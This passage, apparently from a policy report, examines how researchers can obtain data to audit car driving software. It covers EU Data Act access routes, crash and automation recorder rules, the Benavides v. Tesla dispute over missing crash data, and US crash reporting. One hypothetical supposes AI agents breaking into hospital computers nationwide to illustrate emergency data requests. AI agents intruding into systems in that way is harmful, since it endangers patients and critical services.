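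Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical owners. Suppose that 10% of owners have experienced false braking and that these owners are three times as likely as others to join. They would then make up 25% of the sample. Enthusiasts for the technology could distort the result in the other direction. The sample would also lose cars wrecked in crashes, whose data would be the most interesting.

The researchers could reduce this bias by inviting owners at random, if the vehicle registration authority agreed to help, and by counting only events after an owner joins. The comparison before and after the update is more robust than the overall rate, because it covers the same cars and mostly the same drivers in both periods. Season and traffic could still affect it. Ideally, some cars would receive the update later than others, but only the manufacturer can arrange that.

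### Data that public bodies obtain

Articles 14 to 21 create a different route, through public bodies. National, regional and local authorities, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies can require a company to supply data if they show an "exceptional need". They may then share the data with researchers. These articles cover any private-sector data, not just data from connected products, so they could apply to a chatbot developer.

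The conditions depend on whether there is an officially declared public emergency, such as a health crisis, a natural disaster or a major cybersecurity incident. In an emergency, public bodies can request personal data if other data are not enough, and larger companies must supply the data for free. Outside an emergency, a public body can obtain only non-personal data. It must need the data for a specific task explicitly assigned to it by law, and must first have tried all other means of getting them, including buying them. The company can then charge its costs plus a reasonable margin.

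Suppose AI agents break into hospital computers across a country and the government declares an emergency. To restore services safely, the health ministry could ask the developer for logs of what the agents did and which model versions were running. It could then give the logs to a university to work out how the agents got in. The ministry could not use these articles to investigate a crime, for which authorities have other powers.

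To qualify, the university would have to work on a nonprofit basis or have a public-interest mission recognised in law. It would not qualify if companies had significant influence over it that could give them preferential access to the results. It could use the data only for research compatible with the ministry's original purpose. The ministry would have to notify the developer before sharing the data, and the developer could complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The university could keep its copy for up to six months after the ministry deleted its own, which would leave little time to answer a reviewer's questions or for anyone to repeat the analysis.

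Researchers cannot start this process themselves. However, according to the preamble, some research organisations are public sector bodies, so a state university might try to make its own request. It would still need an emergency or a specific task set out in law, and a general research mandate would probably not be enough.

### How the Digital Omnibus would narrow public access

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the Data Act. Under the proposal, public bodies could obtain company data almost exclusively in public emergencies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. A new Article 15a would replace the current definition of exceptional need and cover responding to an emergency, mitigating it and supporting the recovery. Data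 Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* calls the access that would remain an "emergency button".

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that authorities would lose access to data for health, environmental monitoring and market surveillance (checking that products on sale are safe and lawful). The Act leaves inspectors' powers under other laws intact, so the loss for market surveillance would be smaller than this objection suggests. But the express permission to share data with researchers covers only data that a public body has obtained under these articles, not data that inspectors obtain under other laws.

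The difference matters for AI research because many harms build up slowly. If a fault in a driver-assistance system caused one serious crash a month across Europe, governments would probably not declare an emergency. Under the current text, a transport agency could at least argue that it needed non-personal data to carry out a task set by law. It is hard to estimate how much would be lost in practice, because the current conditions are already so strict that few agencies may be able to meet them.

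A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would still allow access outside emergencies for clearly defined public-interest purposes, with safeguards. It would also remove the word "mitigation" from the emergency rules as too broad. The committee only advises on the package, which other committees are leading.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, so the EU is set to miss its leaders' target of finishing the package by the end of 2026. Until they agree, the 2023 rules continue to apply. The package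 would also give manufacturers a new reason to refuse owners' requests, the risk that trade secrets could reach countries with weak legal protection.

### Enforcement and the design duty

Each EU country must appoint at least one authority to enforce the Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025. Germany, home to several of Europe's largest carmakers, did so more than eight months later, when a law giving the job to the Bundesnetzagentur took effect on 30 May 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The agency now handles complaints and can investigate companies and impose penalties. It was already short of staff for its work on the Digital Services Act.

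Another part of the Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2026, requires manufacturers to design connected products placed on the market after that date so that users can easily access the data by default. Access must be direct "where relevant and technically feasible". The European Commission interprets this as letting carmakers choose between direct access and access through their own servers. A carmaker that supplies data through the car's diagnostic socket cannot make the owner buy a special tool to read it.

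The design duty should make studies like the one with 500 cars easier to run as newer models replace older ones, but it doesn't require manufacturers to record more data. When carmakers decide what data to make retrievable, the Commission only encourages them to consider how important basic data such as speed, location and mileage are to independent repairers and other services. It doesn't mention safety researchers in that passage.

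Outsiders will find it difficult to measure how much people use these rights. The Act requires authorities to publish public bodies' requests online, with an exception for public security, but there is no such register for owners' requests. Companies must at least notify the national authority when they refuse data to protect trade secrets. Simmons & Simmons report that several governments wanted to abolish that duty because they considered it too bureaucratic. Without it, regulators would learn of refusals only through complaints.

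### What manufacturers want changed

When the Data Act took effect, the German carmakers' association VDA (2025) welcomed it and promoted ADAXO, its own concept for providing vehicle data. Parts suppliers, who need data that carmakers control, welcomed the Commission's guidance in CLEPA's *Guidance on vehicle data brings fair competition closer*. Tyre makers went further and called for a separate law on vehicle data, according to the European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA welcomes EU guidance on vehicle data act* (2025).

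Manufacturers' main complaint is that they may have to help their rivals. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, the Act forces European companies to share product data with competitors anywhere in the world if a customer asks, even when the data contain trade secrets. The Act forbids recipients to use the data to develop a competing product, but the concern is reasonable because a manufacturer may struggle to prove that a foreign rival has done so.

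The Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) has asked the EU to exclude trade secrets from the Data Act altogether. This would also affect researchers, who are not the competitors that industry is worried about. Under the Act, the company is the first to identify which data are trade secrets. If calling data a trade secret were enough to exclude it, a carmaker could try to withhold the brake and steering signals that an auditor needs to reconstruct what the software did.

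The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *The Data Act is creating doors that no company is knocking on* argues that data sharing should be voluntary by default, with codes of conduct for each industry, because demand for the data is low and hackers could exploit some of the new access points. The security concern is serious for products such as cars, which receive commands over the internet. Low demand is a weaker argument, because Germany had no enforcement authority for most of the Act's first year and the design duty had not yet begun. If sharing became voluntary, a university that suspected a fault in a carmaker's driver assistance would need that carmaker's permission to obtain the data.

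## Recorders in cars: what they store and who may read it

The Data Act lets car owners request data but does not require manufacturers to record any. Vehicle safety rules require new cars in the EU to have a crash recorder, and cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey must also have an automation recorder. The EU does not require either device to store what the driving software detected.

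### What a crash recorder stores

UNECE, a UN commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and many other countries, sets the technical requirements in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). A crash recorder holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, which it constantly overwrites. It saves the data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, in the direction of travel or sideways. It also saves the data when an airbag or similar device fires, or when a system that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

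Even an emergency stop does not slow a car quickly enough to trigger the recorder. Braking near the limit of tyre grip takes only about 5 km/h off a car's speed in 150 milliseconds. If driving software brakes hard for a shadow and nothing hits the car, the crash recorder saves nothing, so a university could not use it to count false braking.

For the five seconds before a crash, the recorder stores the speed, the steering angle, the accelerator position and whether the driver was pressing the brake pedal, each twice a second. It also stores the status of any driver-assistance functions the car has, including adaptive cruise control, automated steering and automatic emergency braking. For emergency braking, it records whether the system was warning the driver, braking, faulty, switched off or inactive. During the impact, the recorder stores the change in speed 100 times a second for up to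 a quarter of a second, along with the timing of the airbags.

The memory must hold at least three events. A new event can overwrite an old one unless an airbag or the pedestrian protection activated in the old one. The driver cannot switch the recorder off, and the data must survive a power failure and the standard crash tests. The regulation excludes the location, date and time of the crash, the vehicle identification number, information about the driver, and any sound or video.

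All new cars and vans registered in the EU have needed such a recorder since July 2024, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022). The requirement has applied to new models of trucks and buses since January 2026 and will cover all new trucks and buses from January 2029, according to the EUDARTS Group, an association of crash investigators.

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets a common format for crash recorders but does not require manufacturers to fit them, although nearly all do. Its mandatory fields include speed, accelerator and brake but not the status of driver-assistance functions. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator decided to lengthen the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raise the recording rate from 2 readings a second to 10, which would give investigators about 200 speed readings per crash instead of 10.

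Governments and manufacturers are also discussing changes to the UN regulation. Under proposals listed in *UN R160* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder would store inattention warnings given to drivers using driver assistance up to four minutes before a collision, and drowsiness warnings given up to ten minutes before. Another proposal would make the recorder save data whenever the automatic emergency brake demands hard braking, even without a crash. Auditors could then study some false alarms and near misses, if the car's memory had not yet overwritten them. They would have to wait, because the draft lets manufacturers rely on approvals under the older rules until at least September 2031, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

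### What an automation recorder stores

Automation recorders are much rarer. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires one in cars with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The rule does not cover ordinary driver assistance, where the driver must watch the road throughout. Most cars whose software can steer therefore have a crash recorder but are not required to have an automation recorder.

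The automation recorder logs specific events rather than recording continuously. It adds an entry when the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating. It also adds one when the system signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, stops the car because the driver has not responded, or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver unbuckling the seat belt. The software version that was running must also be identifiable.

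In an invented example, a car's log reads "takeover request, unplanned event" at 18:04:11, "driver override, steering" at 18:04:19 and "crash recorder triggered" at 18:04:21. An investigator could conclude that the driver had about ten seconds' warning and had been in control for about two seconds when the car crashed. The investigator could not tell from the log what the unplanned event was. It might have been roadworks, heavy rain or a lorry that the software detected too late.

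The regulation leaves the storage period to national law. A note in it mentions that one country recommends room for 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months of use, or roughly 14 entries a day. When the memory is full, the recorder deletes the oldest entries first. In the UK, manufacturers seeking approval must explain how to download the log and how long the car keeps it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

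China requires cars with automated driving to record more. Its mandatory standard GB 44497, which began to apply in January 2026, requires a log of similar events and continuous data around collisions, with fields that describe the car's surroundings as well as its movements. These fields could help an auditor work out what the software had to react to.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems may also add to the European fields. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd's (2025) summary of their technical advice, reports that a UN working group was defining the data that future automation recorders should store for investigating incidents and monitoring safety performance. Drafts of the regulation also required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report problems to the authorities that had approved those vehicles. Researchers would see the reports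 only if the authorities passed them on.

### What the fields can settle

An investigator with both recorders from the same car can answer most questions about who was driving, but few about the software's reasoning. The table applies to cars that meet UN Regulations 160 and 157.

| Question | Crash recorder | Automation recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system on? | Yes, function by function, for the last five seconds | Yes, with date and time |
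| Did it ask the driver to take over? | No | Yes, with a category of reason |
| Did the driver brake, steer or accelerate? | Yes, twice a second | Only if this overrode the system |
| Did the emergency brake act? | Yes | Only as part of an emergency manoeuvre by the automated system |
| Which software version was running? | No | Yes |
| Where did it happen? | No | No |
| What did the software detect? | No | No |
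| Why did it act, or fail to act? | No | Only in broad categories, such as a system failure |

Crash recorder data lacks the car's software version, which is a serious gap. The EU requires the data to identify the vehicle's precise "type, variant and version", but these terms describe the approved model, such as its body and engine, and would not reveal a software update.

Neither device supplies exposure data, such as the hours a system was in use. Both can show that a system was on when a car crashed, but a crash recorder stores nothing about uneventful journeys. Researchers could estimate the hours of use from an automation recorder's log of activations if someone collected the logs from many cars that had not crashed.

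### Who may read a recorder in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, which made crash recorders compulsory, allows national authorities to receive their data, but only for accident research and analysis, which includes approving vehicle parts. The regulation does not mention universities. Unlike the Digital Services Act, which provides both for vetted researchers, it has no application procedure for researchers and no deadline for a decision. A research team therefore depends for access on its national law and on the authority's willingness to work with it.

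The data are also hard to collect. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, it must be impossible to retrieve them wirelessly. Someone has to unlock the car and plug a reading tool into its diagnostic port, or connect directly to the recorder if the port no longer works. A team that wanted data on 300 crashes would need access to 300 damaged cars before their owners repaired or scrapped them. The ban on wireless retrieval protects drivers from remote surveillance, but it also means that crash data are not automatically collected in one place.

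The EU also requires the data to be anonymous. The recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. Nobody may supply the data together with information that links it to a person. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council told Global Highways that leaving out time and location makes the data "virtually useless to road safety researchers".

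Mütze's judgment is too harsh for some purposes. A researcher comparing how often emergency brakes act in two car models needs the model and the brake status, and the recorder supplies both. But many questions about driving software depend on time and place. A researcher needs the date to sort crashes into those before and after a software update, and the location to check whether a system keeps failing at the same kind of junction. Police at the scene know both, so a national authority could add them. It would have to make sure that the combination did not identify anyone, because a date, a village and a car model together often would.

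American carmakers have questioned whether crash recorders should serve research. An expert from their policy council stressed at a UN meeting that the device "was not intended as a research tool", according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. That does not fit EU law, which names accident research as the purpose for which authorities may have the data. The UN regulation also says the data should help investigate crashes, analyse safety equipment and develop safer cars. The remark fits better with the American rule, which still lets manufacturers choose whether to install a recorder.

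### Research access in the United States and Germany

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 is clearer about researchers' access. Under the act, crash recorder data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others may retrieve them only in listed cases, such as with the owner's consent or a court's permission. Traffic safety research is one of these cases, as long as the researcher does not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number with the data.

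This exception removes a legal obstacle but does not require anyone to help. A researcher has to find whoever holds the wrecked car, often an insurer, a police force or a salvage yard, and persuade them to allow a download. Reading the data is then fairly easy, because Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for it commercially available. The Act covers only crash recorders as Part 563 defines them, so the exception does not cover camera footage or data on a manufacturer's servers.

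Research with American crash recorders is well established. Federal investigators study a sample of crashes and download the recorder data with the owners' consent, and the government publishes the readings without names. Crash researchers use these readings to study how drivers brake and steer before an impact. The data are less useful for auditing driving software because the mandatory fields do not show whether any such software was on.

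Germany has gone furthest in providing for research on automated driving, with separate rules for cars with and without a driver. If a car has a driver who may have to take over, its automation recorder must store the time and the car's position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover or a fault occurs. The UN regulations omit position, which shows where each event happened. The owner normally has to keep the data for six months, or for three years if there has been an accident. In that case, third parties may receive the data in anonymised form for accident research.

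A 2021 law requires the keepers of driverless vehicles to store data when, for example, a human supervisor intervenes or the vehicle has an accident or a near miss. The data include position, speed, software status, weather conditions and the times when the driving function was switched on and off. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand these data to check that the vehicles operate safely. It may then give the non-personal part to universities, other research institutes and public bodies with research or planning duties.

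This rule lets the KBA, a public authority, collect data on near misses and software from every operator and share them with researchers, who do not have to find each vehicle themselves. But the KBA is permitted, not required, to share the data, so a university whose request it refuses has no clear right to them. The data's value also depends largely on what counts as personal, since a series of exact positions can reveal where a passenger lives. No published study appears to have used this provision yet, and few driverless vehicles operate in Germany.

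### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

Manufacturers often record much more than the law requires. A lawsuit in Florida showed how much data one car had stored about its crash, and how hard it was for outsiders to get it.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

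The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither sounded an alert nor applied its emergency brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert. The car gave no cause for the abort. The sides disagreed on whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

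A crash recorder built to the current UN standard would have settled several of these points. It would have stored the speed and the status of the emergency brake, and shown that the accelerator was pressed and that automated steering ended between 2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. The data would also have provided a check on McGee's statement to the police that he hit the brakes the moment he sat up, which conflicts with the court's finding that he did not brake before the collision.

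The same recorder would have missed much of what the trial was about. It would not have stored the objects the car detected, or the alert 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while McGee kept his foot on the accelerator. Tesla's records also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often got around this by stopping briefly, putting the car in park and setting off again. An auditor studying how people misuse driver assistance would need that kind of history, which no crash recorder rule requires.

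### The missing snapshot

The car had saved the most useful evidence in a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The file contained sensor video, messages between the car's computers and crash recorder data, according to Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent the file to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. The UN regulation, by contrast, requires crash recorder data to stay in the car until someone retrieves them or a later event overwrites them.

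About two months after the crash, David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit, according to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui.

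The Benavides family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. Starting in May 2023, they asked for the crash data and for an "augmented" video, which Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what the car's software detected and planned. Tesla handed over footage from the forward cameras and some diagnostic logs but said that it had no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla told the court that it normally indexes each snapshot by the number of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip number. It could not find either number on its servers and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

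In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker the plaintiffs had hired, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence. In October he worked from a forensic copy instead and, within minutes, found the data marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Over the next few days he made an augmented video from the snapshot. Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, presented the findings as an expert witness.

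The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it, and asked the court to rule against the company for doing so. A Tesla software manager had testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers from the start but called its failure to find them a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the file, because the file proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

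Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. Tesla's explanation is worrying for researchers even if it is entirely true. The company searched its own servers under a legal duty to produce the file and wrongly told a court that the file was not there. An outside researcher given the same answer could not have disproved it without the car's computer and someone able to read it.

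### How the two sides read the same data

The argument over blame continued after the data was recovered. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, distances it would cover in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The video also shows the software planning a path straight through the parked vehicle. The plaintiffs said the logs would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before the impact. They argued that the data proved the car had the information it needed to warn McGee and failed to do so.

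Tesla relied instead on McGee's acknowledgment that a driver watching the road would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at that speed. McGee also accepted that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. Even the plaintiffs' expert Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said the steering function was for highways and other limited-access roads.

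The snapshot could show what the car had detected, but whether the car should have acted depends on how the system was designed and what a company may expect of drivers. To judge that, an auditor would also need design documents, test results and data from other cars on similar roads. The plaintiffs could demand such material from Tesla because they were suing it, but the recorder laws would not have entitled them to any of it.

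In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. This included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute over the snapshot had probably had a significant impact on the jury, and Tesla complained in its request for a new trial that the dispute was irrelevant.

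Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring manufacturers to adopt non-standard features. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

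The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening control over crash data and that he could not extract the file if the same accident happened today. European law would only partly replace his work. In a case like the Florida one, the Data Act would let McGee, as the car's owner, request the raw sensor data that Tesla had kept, but it would not give that right to the people his car hit.

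## Crash reports from automated vehicles in the United States

US researchers can get a basic account of many crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The plaintiffs in the Florida case had to sue Tesla to learn what its car had recorded, but NHTSA posts these reports online every month. Researchers have already used them to compare robotaxis with human drivers.

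### Which crashes companies must report

The duty to report crashes comes from a Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued under its power to demand information about possible safety defects. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. The first version went to 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The current list has 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of chips and software. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

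The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Waymo's robotaxis use automated driving systems, and Tesla reports crashes of its own Robotaxi service under that category. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Tesla customers' cars are Level 2. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software switched off just beforehand.

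| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
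| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified the facts. The threshold for reporting can be low. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, from The Machine Record, reproduces a September 2026 report in which a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger alleged that they had sought medical care. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

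Companies still differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of most airbag deployments, while one whose cars do not may learn of a crash only if somebody complains. A company may therefore report more driver-assistance crashes because it has better data rather than because its software is worse. Consumer Reports, the consumer testing organisation, criticised the 2025 amendment for doing little about under-reporting.

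The files also need a lot of cleaning. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, some companies classified driver assistance as automated driving, or automated driving as driver assistance. One crash could have several records, because more than one company could report it and each update added a record.

### What companies black out

Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a free-text description of the crash. They must mark the words in the narrative that they consider confidential and justify the claim. NHTSA can reject the claim, but until it does, it publishes the report with the claimed information blacked out. The remaining fields, such as the place, the speed and the worst injury, show what happened in outline, but to work out why it happened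 and whether an update was responsible, an auditor would use the three fields that companies can withhold.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that redacted the narrative in every crash report, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla released the narratives for all 17 crashes. Electrek, which had often criticised the secrecy, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

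The released text also showed, as the other fields did not, that in two of the crashes a remote operator had taken control after the safety monitor in the car asked for help. One car drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. An auditor with only the redacted reports might have blamed the software for both. After a third such crash, in Houston, Tesla stated for the first time in the operator field that a remote person was driving, according to Electrek (2026).

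Tesla still withholds crash narratives for driver assistance in customers' cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three further cases and on how little the public can learn from the redacted records.

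Tesla marks the withheld text as confidential business information. When the Washington Post sued for the data, the company told a federal court in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. An auditor would want to make the same comparison, so Tesla's objection also applies to safety research.

Waymo discloses much more. It publishes its mileage by city, which no national law requires, and presents this as a way for others to check its safety record. Its good results also give it a commercial reason to publish. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's reports from June 2025 to April 2026 identify three software versions. Even so, nearly all the automated-driving narratives from 2021 to 2024 that outside researchers read contained some redactions.

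### Pressure to report less, and to report more

Reuters reported in late 2024, according to Consumer Reports, that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order. NHTSA kept it but made changes that the law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, described as a move that "significantly eases some of the reporting obligations". The agency dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes only because a vehicle needed towing, and of many minor crashes in which another car hit a stationary robotaxi.

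The main argument for cutting back reporting is the burden on companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, estimates this burden at 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies. That is an average of 175 hours per company, or a little over four weeks of one employee's time, though large operators spend far more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the US, disputed the estimate and asked for the five-day deadline to count only business days. NHTSA refused to change the deadline. It also rejected a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems, because reports on those systems had informed many investigations.

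Others wanted more data, but NHTSA declined to collect mileage or near misses, or to have anyone independently verify the reports. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and noted that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This meets the regulator's needs but gives researchers no mileage data. NHTSA did promise to consider ways of presenting the data that would help the public review them.

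NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It had announced a proposal for November 2025, according to Mondaq, but was still planning one in the May 2026 notice. No proposal appears to have followed by early December. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

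### California's reports

California's reporting rules predate the federal order and require more data. Since 2014, companies testing automated vehicles in the state have had to report every collision that causes an injury or any property damage. They must also file yearly reports on disengagements, which occur when the software or a human driver ends automated driving. These reports include the miles driven, which the federal order does not require.

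Companies reported 23.4 million miles in their yearly reports from December 2020 to November 2024, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). But these reports cover testing and exclude paid service under a deployment permit, and Waymo alone drove about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024.

The same study divides the number of incidents in its own database by California's mileage and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, which it calls comparable to the rate for human drivers. That rate implies only about 39 incidents in four years, but companies reported more than 400 crashes to NHTSA from San Francisco alone over roughly the same period. The rate therefore mostly reflects which incidents were included in the database.

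In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles immobilized in traffic. Such data could reveal problems that never lead to a crash. NHTSA, however, wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules and encourages states to align their reporting with the federal order.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

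Waymo's own researchers have published the most detailed comparisons. Kusano and colleagues (2024) studied 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Their 2025 article in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to Fortune (2026), Waymo has since reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles.

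Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million miles, also co-written by Waymo employees, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

The most useful outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving the automated vehicle, which left 736.

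Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police statistics, so the researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, excluding motorways.

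More than half of all US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, never reached police records, so the human benchmark seriously undercounts crashes. Waymo's researchers correct for this by adding an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead remove the Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported. Both comparisons favour Waymo by a wide margin, which is reassuring because the two approaches have different weaknesses.

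Road type is harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have spent more time on slow streets, but mileage by speed limit is not available for either group.

Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but the injury figures need more caution because about half of the Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this standard as a description of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a system "safe".

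The IIHS study is an independent analysis of data from Waymo, which supplied both the crash narratives and the mileage. A small error in the mileage would not matter much, because Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of 50 million. For a company with a smaller advantage, an error in an unchecked mileage figure could change whether its vehicles appear safer than human drivers.

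### Working out a crash rate

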